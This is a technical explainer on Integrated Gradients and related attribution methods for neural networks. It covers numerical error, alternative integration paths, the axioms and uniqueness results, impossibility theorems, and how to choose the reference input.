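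The comparison in step 6 can miss errors in individual scores. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error in the total. But errors in different features can cancel, so Swain and Singhi treat the gap as a lower bound on the true error. For example, suppose a model computes f(a) − f(b), where f is the saturating function above, and both inputs go from 0 to 2. The exact attributions are 1 and −1. Five steps give 0.8 and −0.8. Both scores are off by 20%, but the gap is zero because they sum to 0, exactly the change in output.

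A better test is to double the number of steps and compare the scores one by one. *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026) compares 16 points with 32 and goes on to 64 or 128 if the scores still differ by more than about 0.1%. But a single doubling can mislead. In the example, ten steps also give 0.8 and −0.8 because one sample lands on the kink, and the error first shows at 20 steps, when the scores become 0.9 and −0.9. A stable ranking of features isn't enough either, because the values can still be inaccurate, as in cases that Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) constructed in *XU-RS*.

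Placing the samples well can reduce the number of steps needed. Swain and Singhi found that the gradients change fastest about a tenth of the way along the line from a black image to a photograph, when the picture becomes bright enough for the model to respond to it. Sampling more densely there cut the average gap from 71% to 40% at 16 steps, but made almost no difference at 128 steps.

### What it costs

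IG needs a forward and a backward pass for every step, while DeepLIFT needs only a single backward pass. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) estimates that IG takes one to two orders of magnitude more computation than methods that need a single gradient. The points on a straight line are known in advance, so a graphics processor can handle many at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. The extra computation is often tolerable for one explanation, but it becomes an obstacle when developers compute attributions during training to discourage a model from using unwanted features. Hesse and colleagues cite a case where this made training thirty times slower.

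IG needs only one gradient when a ReLU network has no biases and the reference is all zeros. Halving the input to such a network halves the output, and the gradient is the same everywhere between the reference and the input, so IG equals gradient times input. This is why the two methods gave the same scores for the minimum network, a − ReLU(a − b). Hesse and colleagues therefore propose building networks without biases, and report that accuracy fell surprisingly little in the two applications they tried. The shortcut doesn't work for existing networks that have biases.

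### Paths in general

Nothing in the proof of completeness requires a straight line. Let γ(α) be any smooth path that starts at the reference and ends at the input. A path method gives feature i the score

∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(α) dα

where γᵢ′(α) is the speed at which feature i is moving. On the straight line, this speed is always xᵢ − xᵢ′, which gives IG. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′) on every path, but the path determines how they divide it.

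IG moves both features from 0 to 1 along a straight line, which splits the product x₁ × x₂ equally between them. If x₁ moved first instead, the output would stay at 0 until x₂ moved, so x₁ would get an attribution of 0 and x₂ would get 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it treats interchangeable features alike.

### Why the straight line can give noisy scores

IG maps of photographs often have high scores scattered over the background. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, trace part of this noise to the path. In one photograph, the output barely changed over the last 70% of the path, while the gradients stayed large. At each step, the pixels received large positive and negative contributions that cancelled in the total. Because the gradients were correlated from step to step, each pixel's contributions did not average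 out along the path, and pixels with no bearing on the prediction received sizeable scores.

*IDGI* (2023) describes the same effect geometrically. Each step has one component that changes the output and another that doesn't, but both add to the scores.

However, scores that cancel can be real contributions rather than noise. If a model computes 3a − 3b and both inputs rise by 0.1, they contribute 0.3 and −0.3, and the output stays the same. A method that suppressed all such scores would hide features with opposing effects, so a cleaner map isn't necessarily more accurate.

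The straight line can also pass through off-distribution inputs. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dim photograph, which is fairly ordinary. But a language model represents each word or word piece as a vector, and Achara and colleagues note that the average of two such vectors may not represent any word. Sarpong and Commey point out that training does not constrain the gradients in off-distribution regions, yet IG gives them the same weight as the others.

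### Choosing a different path

**Guided IG**, from Kapishnikov and colleagues, uses the model's gradients to determine the path. At each step, the algorithm takes the pixels that haven't reached their final values and moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients. (Sarpong and Commey mistakenly describe the rule as following the steepest gradient.) Pixels with large gradients move later, when their gradients may have shrunk. Each step depends on the one before, so the steps for a single image can't run in parallel.

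They scored the maps by AUROC against objects that people had marked in the photographs. AUROC here is the chance that a random pixel inside the marked area outscores a random pixel outside it. For an Inception model on ImageNet, it rose from 0.655 with IG to 0.712, but on retina scans it fell from 0.833 to 0.619. Forcing the path to rejoin the straight line at 20 points raised the retina score to 0.863 and lowered the ImageNet score slightly, to 0.696.

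These figures measure where the scores fall in the image, which may differ from what the model uses. An edge detector that ignored the model reached 0.610 on the same ImageNet test, not far below IG. Guided IG also has a large numerical error. Swain and Singhi found an average completeness gap of 61% at 128 steps, against 6.6% for IG, so in practice Guided IG's scores may be far from summing to the change in the model's output from the baseline.

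**Blur IG.** In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) start from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpen it. They argue that a perturbation should only remove information, because if it creates a new shape, the output may respond to something that isn't in the image. Gaussian blur never creates new bright or dark spots, whereas mixing an image with random noise can. The blurred copy is also the reference, so the scores explain a different change in output from the one IG explains with a black image.

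Blur IG had an AUROC of 0.738 against boxes drawn around ImageNet objects, compared with 0.710 for IG with a black reference. Xu and colleagues also tested whether the images on the path were natural inputs for the model, by recording the last wrong label it gave before the correct one. On WordNet, a tree of related concepts, that label was on average 8.59 links from the correct one for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a random reference. The difference was small and only just passed their significance test. Their example of a carton correctly classified as eggnog is more persuasive. Blur IG highlighted the printed label, while IG highlighted the top of the carton, and the model classified similar containers without the label as water jugs.

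**Manifold IG.** Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (*Manifold Integrated Gradients*, 2024) try to keep every point on the path realistic. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from that list. The path is the shortest route from the reference to the input through the images the autoencoder can produce. In their example, the model's output rises gradually along this path, but along a straight line it jumps early and then flattens.

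Infidelity is the average squared error when the scores are used to predict how the output changes under perturbation. On photographs of pets, it fell from 7.65 with IG to 1.86. Maximum sensitivity, the most that a small change to the image can alter the map, fell from 0.87 to 0.17. But Zaher and colleagues trained their classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original photographs, which may favour a path made from the same kind of image.

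Other methods derive the path from the model being explained and need no autoencoder. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) measures distance by how strongly the model responds to a change, and follows the shortest path by that measure. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) plans the path through the model's predictions, altering the image step by step so that the predicted probabilities move towards being equal for every class. Its clearest gain was on Magnitude Aligned Scoring, a perturbation measure that considers the sizes of the scores as well as their order. On other measures, it was only competitive with rival methods.

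**Spectral IG.** Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, object that the straight line adds fine texture at the same rate as large shapes, although networks can react erratically to fine detail. They use singular value decomposition to split the difference between the image and the reference into a sum of simple patterns. Their path adds these patterns in order, starting with those that account for the most difference. A setting called the overlap controls how strictly the path follows this order, and at its maximum the path becomes the straight line again.

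Papers that introduce a path tend to report that it beats the others, on measures of their own choosing. Kim and colleagues at least ran nearly all of the methods on the same networks. Their main measure, DiffID, adds pixels to an image in order of importance, then removes them in the same order, and subtracts the model's average confidence during removal from its average during addition. Higher is better, although the altered images may themselves be off-distribution. The results for a ResNet18 classifier were:

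| Method | ImageNet | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| IG (straight line) | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Guided IG | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Blur IG | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Manifold IG | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Spectral IG | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

Manifold IG makes large gains on infidelity and sensitivity, but on this measure it does no better than the straight-line path. Blur IG, the oldest alternative in the table, beats Spectral IG on two of the three datasets. Spectral IG came first in seven of the nine combinations of three datasets and three networks.

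Spectral IG also did best when Kim and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from the small images of CIFAR-10 and retrained the model. With half the pixels gone, accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than for any other method. Spectral IG takes slightly longer than IG, at 1.21 seconds per image against 1.05. Its advantage seems to be specific to images. In a pilot study on text, it approached IG's results only when the overlap was large, which makes the path nearly straight.

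## What the axioms guarantee and what they leave open

DeepLIFT's rules and the various paths can all give different scores for the same prediction, and it is hard to tell by experiment which to trust. If deleting the highest-scoring pixels barely lowers the output, the attribution method may be at fault, or the model may be reacting oddly to a damaged image. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that told these cases apart, so they listed axioms, properties that a sound method should have, and looked for a method that satisfied them all.

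### Six axioms

- Sensitivity: if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. Gradient times input fails because it gives zero to a saturated feature.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero. An edge detector fails because it highlights outlines whether or not the model responds to them.
- Linearity: if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. Guided IG fails because its path depends on the model's gradients, so the combined model may get a different path from either of its parts.
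- Completeness: the scores account for the whole change in output, as they do in DeepLIFT and IG. This rules out gradient times input again.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. DeepLIFT fails.
- Symmetry: suppose that swapping two features never changes the output. If they share one value in the input and one value in the reference, they get equal scores. A path that always moves the first feature before the second fails.

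| Axiom | Gradient times input | DeepLIFT, Rescale | Guided IG | IG | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dummy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes, if the network's last step is the sum | No | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

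The table describes the exact methods, without numerical error. The symmetry entry for Guided IG relies on a proof by Kapishnikov and colleagues that two interchangeable features get equal scores if their values are equal at every point on the path.

### One function, two DeepLIFT answers

Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate DeepLIFT's failure with two small networks:

f(a, b) = ReLU(ReLU(a) − 1 − ReLU(b))

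g(a, b) = ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(b))

When a is at least 1, ReLU(a) − 1 and ReLU(a − 1) are equal, so the outputs agree. When a is below 1, both outer ReLUs receive zero or less and return 0. The two networks therefore compute the same function.

At (3, 1), with reference (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1. In f, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1, a change of 2, so its multiplier under the Rescale rule is 0.5. Feature a adds 3 to that input and b subtracts 1, so a scores 1.5 and b scores −0.5.

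In g, the inner ReLU's input goes from −1 to 2 while its output goes from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The score of a is 3 × 2/3 = 2, and the score of b is −1.

IG depends only on the function a network computes. Along the line (3α, α), the output is ReLU(2α − 1), which stays at 0 for the first half and then has a gradient of 1 for a and −1 for b. The average gradients are 0.5 and −0.5, so IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

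The 2017 paper's explanation for the problem is that the chain rule holds for derivatives but not for ratios of finite differences. But the inequality it gives is an equality, because the middle difference cancels. Finite ratios multiply correctly along a single chain of neurons. The problem arises when a neuron combines several inputs, because its single multiplier then depends on where the network adds them together.

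Subtracting g from f gives a network whose output is always 0. Rescale gives the two features scores of −0.5 and 0.5, although neither ever affects the output, so the table lists DeepLIFT as failing the dummy axiom too.

Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives different answers for f and g. Their numbers match a version of LRP that leaves the bias out of the denominator. With the bias included, the ε-rule gives both functions the same scores as gradient times input, (3, −1). Guided backpropagation fails sensitivity on the same function. When a stays at 3 and b rises from 0 to 1, the output falls from 2 to 1, but guided backpropagation discards the negative signal and gives b a score of zero.

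Implementation invariance matters when a programmer rewrites a layer without changing its output, because the rewrite can change the DeepLIFT scores, as the two ways of writing a minimum in Captum showed. Separately trained models almost never compute exactly the same function, so a method can satisfy the axiom and still give a different map for each retrained model. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, compared attribution maps from models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The models were similarly accurate, but their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The study discusses this as a problem of implementation invariance, although similar accuracy doesn't show that the models compute the same function.

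### The link to cost sharing

Economists studied a version of the attribution problem decades earlier, when they asked how to split a shared cost. Suppose several departments share a machine, and the total cost F depends on each department's demand for it. The demands are the features, zero demand is the reference, and each department's share of the cost is its attribution.

Aumann–Shapley pricing increases all departments' demands from zero in fixed proportion and charges each department for the extra cost caused by growth in its own demand. This is IG with an all-zeros reference.

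The Shapley value switches the departments from zero to full demand one at a time. Each department's share is the resulting change in cost, averaged over all n! orders of n departments:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders [F(just after i switches) − F(just before i switches)]

Each order is a path along the edges of a box, so the Shapley value is an average of n! path methods. Both rules satisfy all six axioms, yet they often disagree. With the reference at (0, 0):

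| Function | Input | IG | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(a, b) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| min(a + b, 1) | (3, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| a² × b | (1, 1) | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| f, from the DeepLIFT example | (3, 1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers for the minimum "somewhat subjective". Their objections to Shapley values are mainly practical. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which is too many to try every order, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Switching pixels one at a time also creates inputs that mix pixels from the image and the reference, and these may be off-distribution.

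*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) uses products of powers to argue that IG divides credit more fairly than the Shapley value. In *a*¹⁰⁰ × *b*, *a* is a factor a hundred times and *b* once. IG attributes 100/101 of the change from a zero reference to *a*, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Someone could still reasonably prefer the equal split, because the output would be zero if either feature were zero.

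### The uniqueness claim of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance together, a claim they took from a cost-sharing theorem by Friedman. They also claimed that IG is the only path method that satisfies symmetry as well. They acknowledged that Shapley values meet the same axioms if averaging over several paths is allowed. Later work showed that both claims need correction.

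Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found the flaw in the first argument, which relies on Friedman's theorem. The theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that cost shares are never negative. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. The axioms then also allow paths that double back, which the theorem excludes.

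Such paths can give absurd results. Suppose the output is a × b, the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). The path first goes around the unit square: a rises to 1, b rises to 1, a falls to 0, and b falls to 0. This adds 1 to b's score, because b rises while a is 1, and subtracts 1 from a's score, because a falls while b is 1. The path then runs straight to (1, 1), which adds 0.5 to each score. The final scores are −0.5 for a and 1.5 for b, which add up to 1 as completeness requires. But the score for a is negative even though raising a never lowers the output anywhere in the square.

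Lundstrom and colleagues exclude these paths with a further axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature get a negative score if moving any feature from its reference value towards its input value never lowers the output. The only methods left are then path methods in which no feature reverses direction along the path, and averages of such methods. The proof covers smooth functions and extends to ReLU networks unless the paths run along points where the network is not differentiable.

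The second claim fails because symmetry restricts the path only when two features share a starting value and also share an ending value. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, construct a path that is straight in those cases and curved in all others, yet satisfies the symmetry axiom as stated in the 2017 paper. They admit the construction is artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line, which is still the simplest choice.

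Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that IG is the only path method with a single, never-reversing path that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't change the scores. If an input differs from the reference in every feature, rescaling can turn the reference into all zeros and the input into all ones. All the features then share the same starting and ending values, so symmetry requires a straight path, which stays straight when the rescaling is undone.

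They also prove that IG is unique among attribution methods in general under other sets of axioms:

- Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Under proportionality, if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, each score is proportional to the feature's value.
- Linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity, for smooth functions. If one model responds to a feature at least as strongly as another model responds to some second feature, everywhere between the reference and the input, the first feature's score per unit of change must be at least as large.
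- The rule for dividing products of powers, together with a condition that the scores of ever-better polynomial approximations approach those of the function itself.

The case for each result depends on the axiom it adds. Proportionality is sensible for investors who put money into a common fund and share the return. For the capped sum at (3, 1), it requires IG's uneven split and rules out the equal one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

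### Cases the axioms don't cover

Even completeness needs stronger assumptions than Sundararajan and colleagues made in 2017. They required only that the function be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point out that Cantor's staircase meets this condition. It rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Common networks avoid this problem because their slopes are bounded, but completeness also requires that the path not run along a kink.

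For max(a, b), the gradient is undefined everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so IG has no defined value. Software still returns scores, but they depend on how the code computes the maximum. If it uses b + ReLU(a − b) and sets the ReLU's gradient to 0 at the kink, the scores are (0, 1). If it uses a + ReLU(b − a), they are (1, 0). The calculation therefore breaks both symmetry and implementation invariance, the two axioms meant to favour IG. Exact ties are rare in continuous measurements, but neighbouring pixels often have the same brightness.

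Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that completeness implies sensitivity. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this holds for methods that use paths that never turn back, but not for attribution methods in general. For example, a method that always assigns the whole change in output to the first feature is complete, but it assigns zero to the second feature even when only the second feature has changed.

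None of the six axioms guarantees that similar inputs get similar scores. IG attributes a minimum entirely to the smaller input, so for min(a, b) with b = 1, the scores jump from (0.99, 0) to (0, 1) as a goes from 0.99 to 1.01. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that if the model's gradient changes at a limited rate, so do IG's scores. ReLU networks don't meet this condition because their gradient jumps at every kink.

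Most of the axioms still hold when IG is averaged over a reference distribution. Lundstrom and colleagues restate completeness for this case to require that the scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the references.

### What complete scores hide near the input

Completeness does not imply that slightly increasing an input with a positive attribution would raise the model's score, although users of attribution maps often draw this conclusion. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan applicant, and income has a positive attribution. A slightly higher income might still not have raised the applicant's score.

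Consider two models with one feature each:

up(x) = ReLU(x − 1)

down(x) = x − 2 × ReLU(x − 1.5)

| x | up(x) | down(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 (input) | 1 | 1 |
| 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both models. But at x = 2, a small increase in x raises the first output and lowers the second.

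*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) turns this kind of example into a general result. It treats the user as testing a hypothesis about how the model behaves near the input, for instance that a small rise in income raises the output, against the alternative that the rise lowers it. The user sees the attributions and applies a rule to choose between the two hypotheses. The paper measures the rule by its probability of being right when the first hypothesis is true and its probability of being right when the second is true, each calculated for the model that makes it lowest.

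Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "raises" 70% of the time has a 0.7 chance of being right when the correct answer is "raises" and a 0.3 chance when it isn't. These two chances add up to 1 for anyone who guesses without the attributions. By the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear method, such as IG or SHAP, can bring the sum above 1.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the method must be complete, and when a model is additive (a sum of separate functions, one for each feature), the method must score each feature from its own function alone. This assumption is weaker than full linearity. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with compensating behaviour further away. Piecewise linear functions are rich enough, and ReLU networks can compute them.

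The proof follows the pattern of the two small models. In an additive model, the assumptions set feature j's score to fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(xⱼ′), the change in that feature's own function between the reference and the input. The function can then be altered near the input and adjusted elsewhere to keep this difference, and so every score, the same. Because the scores are the same, a rule that returns "raises" with probability p for the original model must do so for the altered one, so it is right with probability p for one model and 1 − p for the other.

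Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to describing local behaviour and to two practical tasks. One is recourse, which means finding a change that would get a person a better decision. The other is identifying spurious features, which means checking whether the model relies on something it should ignore. A feature can score zero because its function rises and then falls back to its starting value, even though the output is very sensitive to that feature at the input.

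A worst-case theorem does not show how often trained models behave so badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on eight datasets. They plotted the results as ROC curves, which show a test's rate of correct detections against its rate of false alarms as the threshold varies. Guessing gives a diagonal line, and the curves for IG and SHAP were often close to it. The paper does not report the areas under these curves, so it gives no single figure for how far each method was from guessing.

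The plain gradient does distinguish the two small models, with slopes of 1 and −1 at the input. It isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. IG can credit a saturated feature because it uses the whole path from the reference, but this also means that the model's behaviour far from the input can hide its behaviour nearby.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that completeness and the dummy axiom are too restrictive, since together they fix the scores of every function of a single feature. Adding linearity leaves little freedom in how to score nearly linear models. Any method that satisfies all three axioms gives scores equal to the gradient times the difference from the reference, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model can change the scores only by a limited amount, the remainder is at most proportional to the number of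 features and to the model's greatest curvature.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that known faults of gradient times input may therefore carry over to all these methods. The bound gives little support for this in a ReLU network, because the curvature of a smooth approximation to a kink grows without limit as the approximation gets closer, which makes the bound useless.

### Three replies to the impossibility theorems

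One response is to use more information about the model. In the one-feature case, the attribution divided by the distance from the reference is the average slope between the reference and the input. If x is 2 above its reference and its attribution is 1, the average slope is 0.5. Suppose the slope can change by at most 0.2 for each unit of x. The slope at the input is then within 0.2 of the average, so it lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and a small increase in x must raise the output. This argument doesn't apply to the functions up and down, because their slopes jump.

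Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, develop the idea for tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that was still possible given the model's prediction at the input. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions, even those with bounded slopes, because a model can have any gradient at one point and behave differently right beside it. They become informative when the slopes can change only at a limited rate. SHAP is informative for decision trees if their depth is limited, but not otherwise.

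Their standard is low, since an explanation only has to rule out a few predictions in a tiny region. Failing it is therefore serious, but an explanation can pass it without being useful. The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting attributions for many inputs doesn't solve the problem without some knowledge of the kind of function the model computes. Günther and colleagues suggest publishing an explanation together with information about the model's stability, which someone would first have to establish for a large network.

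Another reply is that IG divides the difference between two outputs along a stated path, and was never meant to describe small changes. For that purpose, a score of 1 is correct for both up and down. Many apparent failures come from reading the score as a measure of something else.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* raises a similar problem with suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help the model cancel noise. Suppose one sensor records a patient's temperature plus some warmth from the room, and a second sensor records only the room. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first predicts fever better. Because it uses the second reading, IG and Shapley values both give the room sensor a nonzero score. The paper counts this as a defect because room temperature has nothing to do with fever, but the score is right if the question is what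 the model uses. The dummy axiom requires a zero score only for features the model ignores, not for every feature unrelated to the target.

Once the user has stated the question exactly, attribution may be unnecessary. To find out whether a slightly higher income would help the applicant, the bank can change the income and run the model again. To check the model's behaviour near the input, it can run the model on random points in that neighbourhood. If the model misbehaves in at least 1% of the neighbourhood, 300 random points will all miss the problem at most about 5% of the time.

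Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for direct queries of this kind, and their worked example takes about 20,000 evaluations. IG usually takes much less compute, but adding more steps along its path would not answer the same question. Direct queries require the user to name the feature and the size of the change in advance. That is easy for income on a loan application but much harder for an image, where changing one pixel rarely answers a question a person would ask.

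## Choosing the reference input

Attribution requires the user to choose a reference, though not to name a feature in advance. The axioms don't help with this choice because IG satisfies them for any reference. The choice depends on what the user wants to know, and Shrikumar and colleagues suggest starting from the question "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

The function f(a, b) = 2a + b outputs 3 at (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, a scores 2 and b scores 1, which explains why the output is 3 instead of 0. If the reference is (1, 0), where the output is already 2, a scores 0 and b's score of 1 explains the remaining difference.

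In the second comparison, feature a scores zero because it equals its reference value, even though its weight in the model is twice that of b. DeepLIFT and IG assign zero to any feature that equals its reference value.

### One temperature map, four references

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show how much the reference can matter in practice. They used 80 climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. Individual simulations differ because of natural variation, while the average over all 80 shows the warming caused by outside influences such as greenhouse gases. A small network with 13 hidden neurons learned to estimate this average global temperature from one simulation's map for the year. For one simulated map of 2022 it returned 15.4°C, and Mamalakis and colleagues explained that figure against four references:

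| Reference | Output on the reference | Sum of the scores | Where the scores were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0°C | 15.4°C | 55°S to 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

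With a zero reference, the attributions explain why the Earth isn't at freezing point, which is of little interest to climate scientists. The Himalayas matter a great deal when the reference is 1850–1880, but not when it is zero. The high latitudes received almost no attribution, even though they had warmed strongly since 1850–1880. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that natural variation there is too large for the network to rely on those regions.

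IG and DeepSHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same reference. Comparing IG on one reference with DeepSHAP on another would therefore make a difference caused by the references look like a difference between the methods.

### The usual choices

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares references for images, using IG on an ImageNet classifier. With a black reference, IG assigned no attribution to the black parts of a killer whale. A reference of any single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. The table also lists the common choices for tabular data and DNA.

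| Reference | What it represents | When it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | No light | Digits on a black background | Black parts of an object score zero |
| Blurred copy | The same scene without detail | Questions about edges and texture | Smooth areas score too little |
| Farthest possible image | Every pixel at its opposite extreme | Avoiding zero differences | It resembles a photographic negative, so the object is still visible |
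| Random noise | No particular image | No colour is neutral | Some pixels match the input by chance |
| Average of the data | A middling case | Measurements that vary around a typical value | The average case may be impossible |
| Background letter frequencies | An average DNA letter at each position | Questions about which letters matter | No real sequence has fractions of letters |
| Shuffled copies of a DNA sequence | The same letters in another order | Questions about motifs | Effects of overall composition disappear |

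Zero is often a bad reference for tabular data. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar were zero, the model would predict a high risk, but a zero reference would attribute none of that risk to blood sugar. An average is usually safer for a measurement like this, but it makes little sense for a yes-or-no column such as smoking status, where the average might be 0.3.

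DNA is encoded as four numbers per position, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the others. Suppose a linear model adds 4 for whichever letter is at a certain position. An all-zeros reference gives that position a score of 4, although changing the letter would not change the output. A reference of background frequencies gives it a score of 0, because every letter adds the same amount as the average letter. Shrikumar and colleagues used background frequencies in their simulated DNA test. They also got sensible results by averaging over shuffled copies of each sequence. Text has no obvious equivalent of either reference, which is one reason language models need separate treatment.

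Choosing the reference that gives the most convincing map can mislead. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with a network trained on images of digits in which the brightness of the top-left corner encoded the answer. The network relied heavily on the corner. An edge detector produced a more natural-looking map by outlining the digit, but that map explained the network's prediction incorrectly.

Deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring the drop in output also doesn't establish which reference is best. On 1,000 images, noise and training images did better than most other references in this test. When the test blurred pixels instead, the blurred reference did equally well. A reference can therefore do well partly because it resembles what the test puts in place of the removed pixels.

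### A neutral output is not enough

Mamalakis and colleagues repeat the original IG paper's advice that a classifier's reference should favour no class. If the model already classifies the reference as a dog, the attribution scores for "dog" depend on the contents of the reference as well as the photograph. Running the model once on the reference is enough to check this. In regression, however, users often want a reference with a distinctive output, as with the average of 1850–1880.

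A reference can produce an output of zero and still be unsuitable. The function 2a + b returns 0 at both (0, 0) and (−1, 2). For the input (1, 1), the reference (0, 0) gives a a score of 2 and b a score of 1, while (−1, 2) gives them scores of 4 and −1. The scores add up to 3 in both cases, but b's score changes sign.

An adversarial reference is a more serious case. Tiny, calculated changes to a photograph can push a network's output almost anywhere, including to equal probabilities for every class. If someone alters a photograph of a dog in this way and uses it as the reference for the original, the reference's output is neutral, but the two images differ only in those changes. The attribution map therefore shows where the changes are instead of what makes the picture a dog. To avoid this, a person should also look at the reference and confirm that it no longer shows a dog.

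### When zero changes its meaning

What zero represents depends on how the data are encoded. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then made a second network for the same digits encoded from −1 to 0. It had the same weights, and only the biases in its first layer were different. If m is the shift in the input, a neuron that used to compute w·x + b now computes

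w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The two networks therefore had the same outputs and gradients for every digit. But gradient times input, LRP and IG with an all-zeros reference produced different maps for the two networks, because zero meant black in one encoding and white in the other. IG gave matching maps when the reference was the darkest value in each dataset.

The same thing happens with 2a + b if we subtract 1 from both features and adjust the constant to compensate. The input (1, 1) becomes (0, 0), which equals the zero reference, so both scores become 0. The old reference is now (−1, −1), and using it restores the scores of 2 and 1.

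Kindermans and colleagues then added a faint drawing of a cat to every digit and again adjusted the biases so that the outputs stayed the same. The cat appeared in the IG maps with both the zero and the black reference. They conclude that a reference can make an explanation misleading, and that someone could exploit this.

However, the fault lies in choosing the reference by a fixed rule. IG gives the same attributions after the shift if the reference is shifted too, because the difference (x + m) − (x′ + m) is still x − x′ and the gradients along the two paths match. In the cat experiment, the old black image corresponds to a faint cat in the new encoding, which a rule such as "use the darkest value" would never produce.

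Many image networks subtract the average colour of the training photographs from their input, so an all-zeros reference represents a plain image of that colour, not a black one. This is easy to miss in a library such as Captum, whose default reference is zeros. Defining the reference in the original units and then preprocessing it in the same way as the input avoids the problem.

### Averaging over many references

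A single reference can influence the attribution scores. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that averaging over a distribution of references makes it less likely that one reference dominates. A black pixel can then receive attribution from comparisons with images where that pixel is bright.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced a version of IG called expected gradients:

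EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

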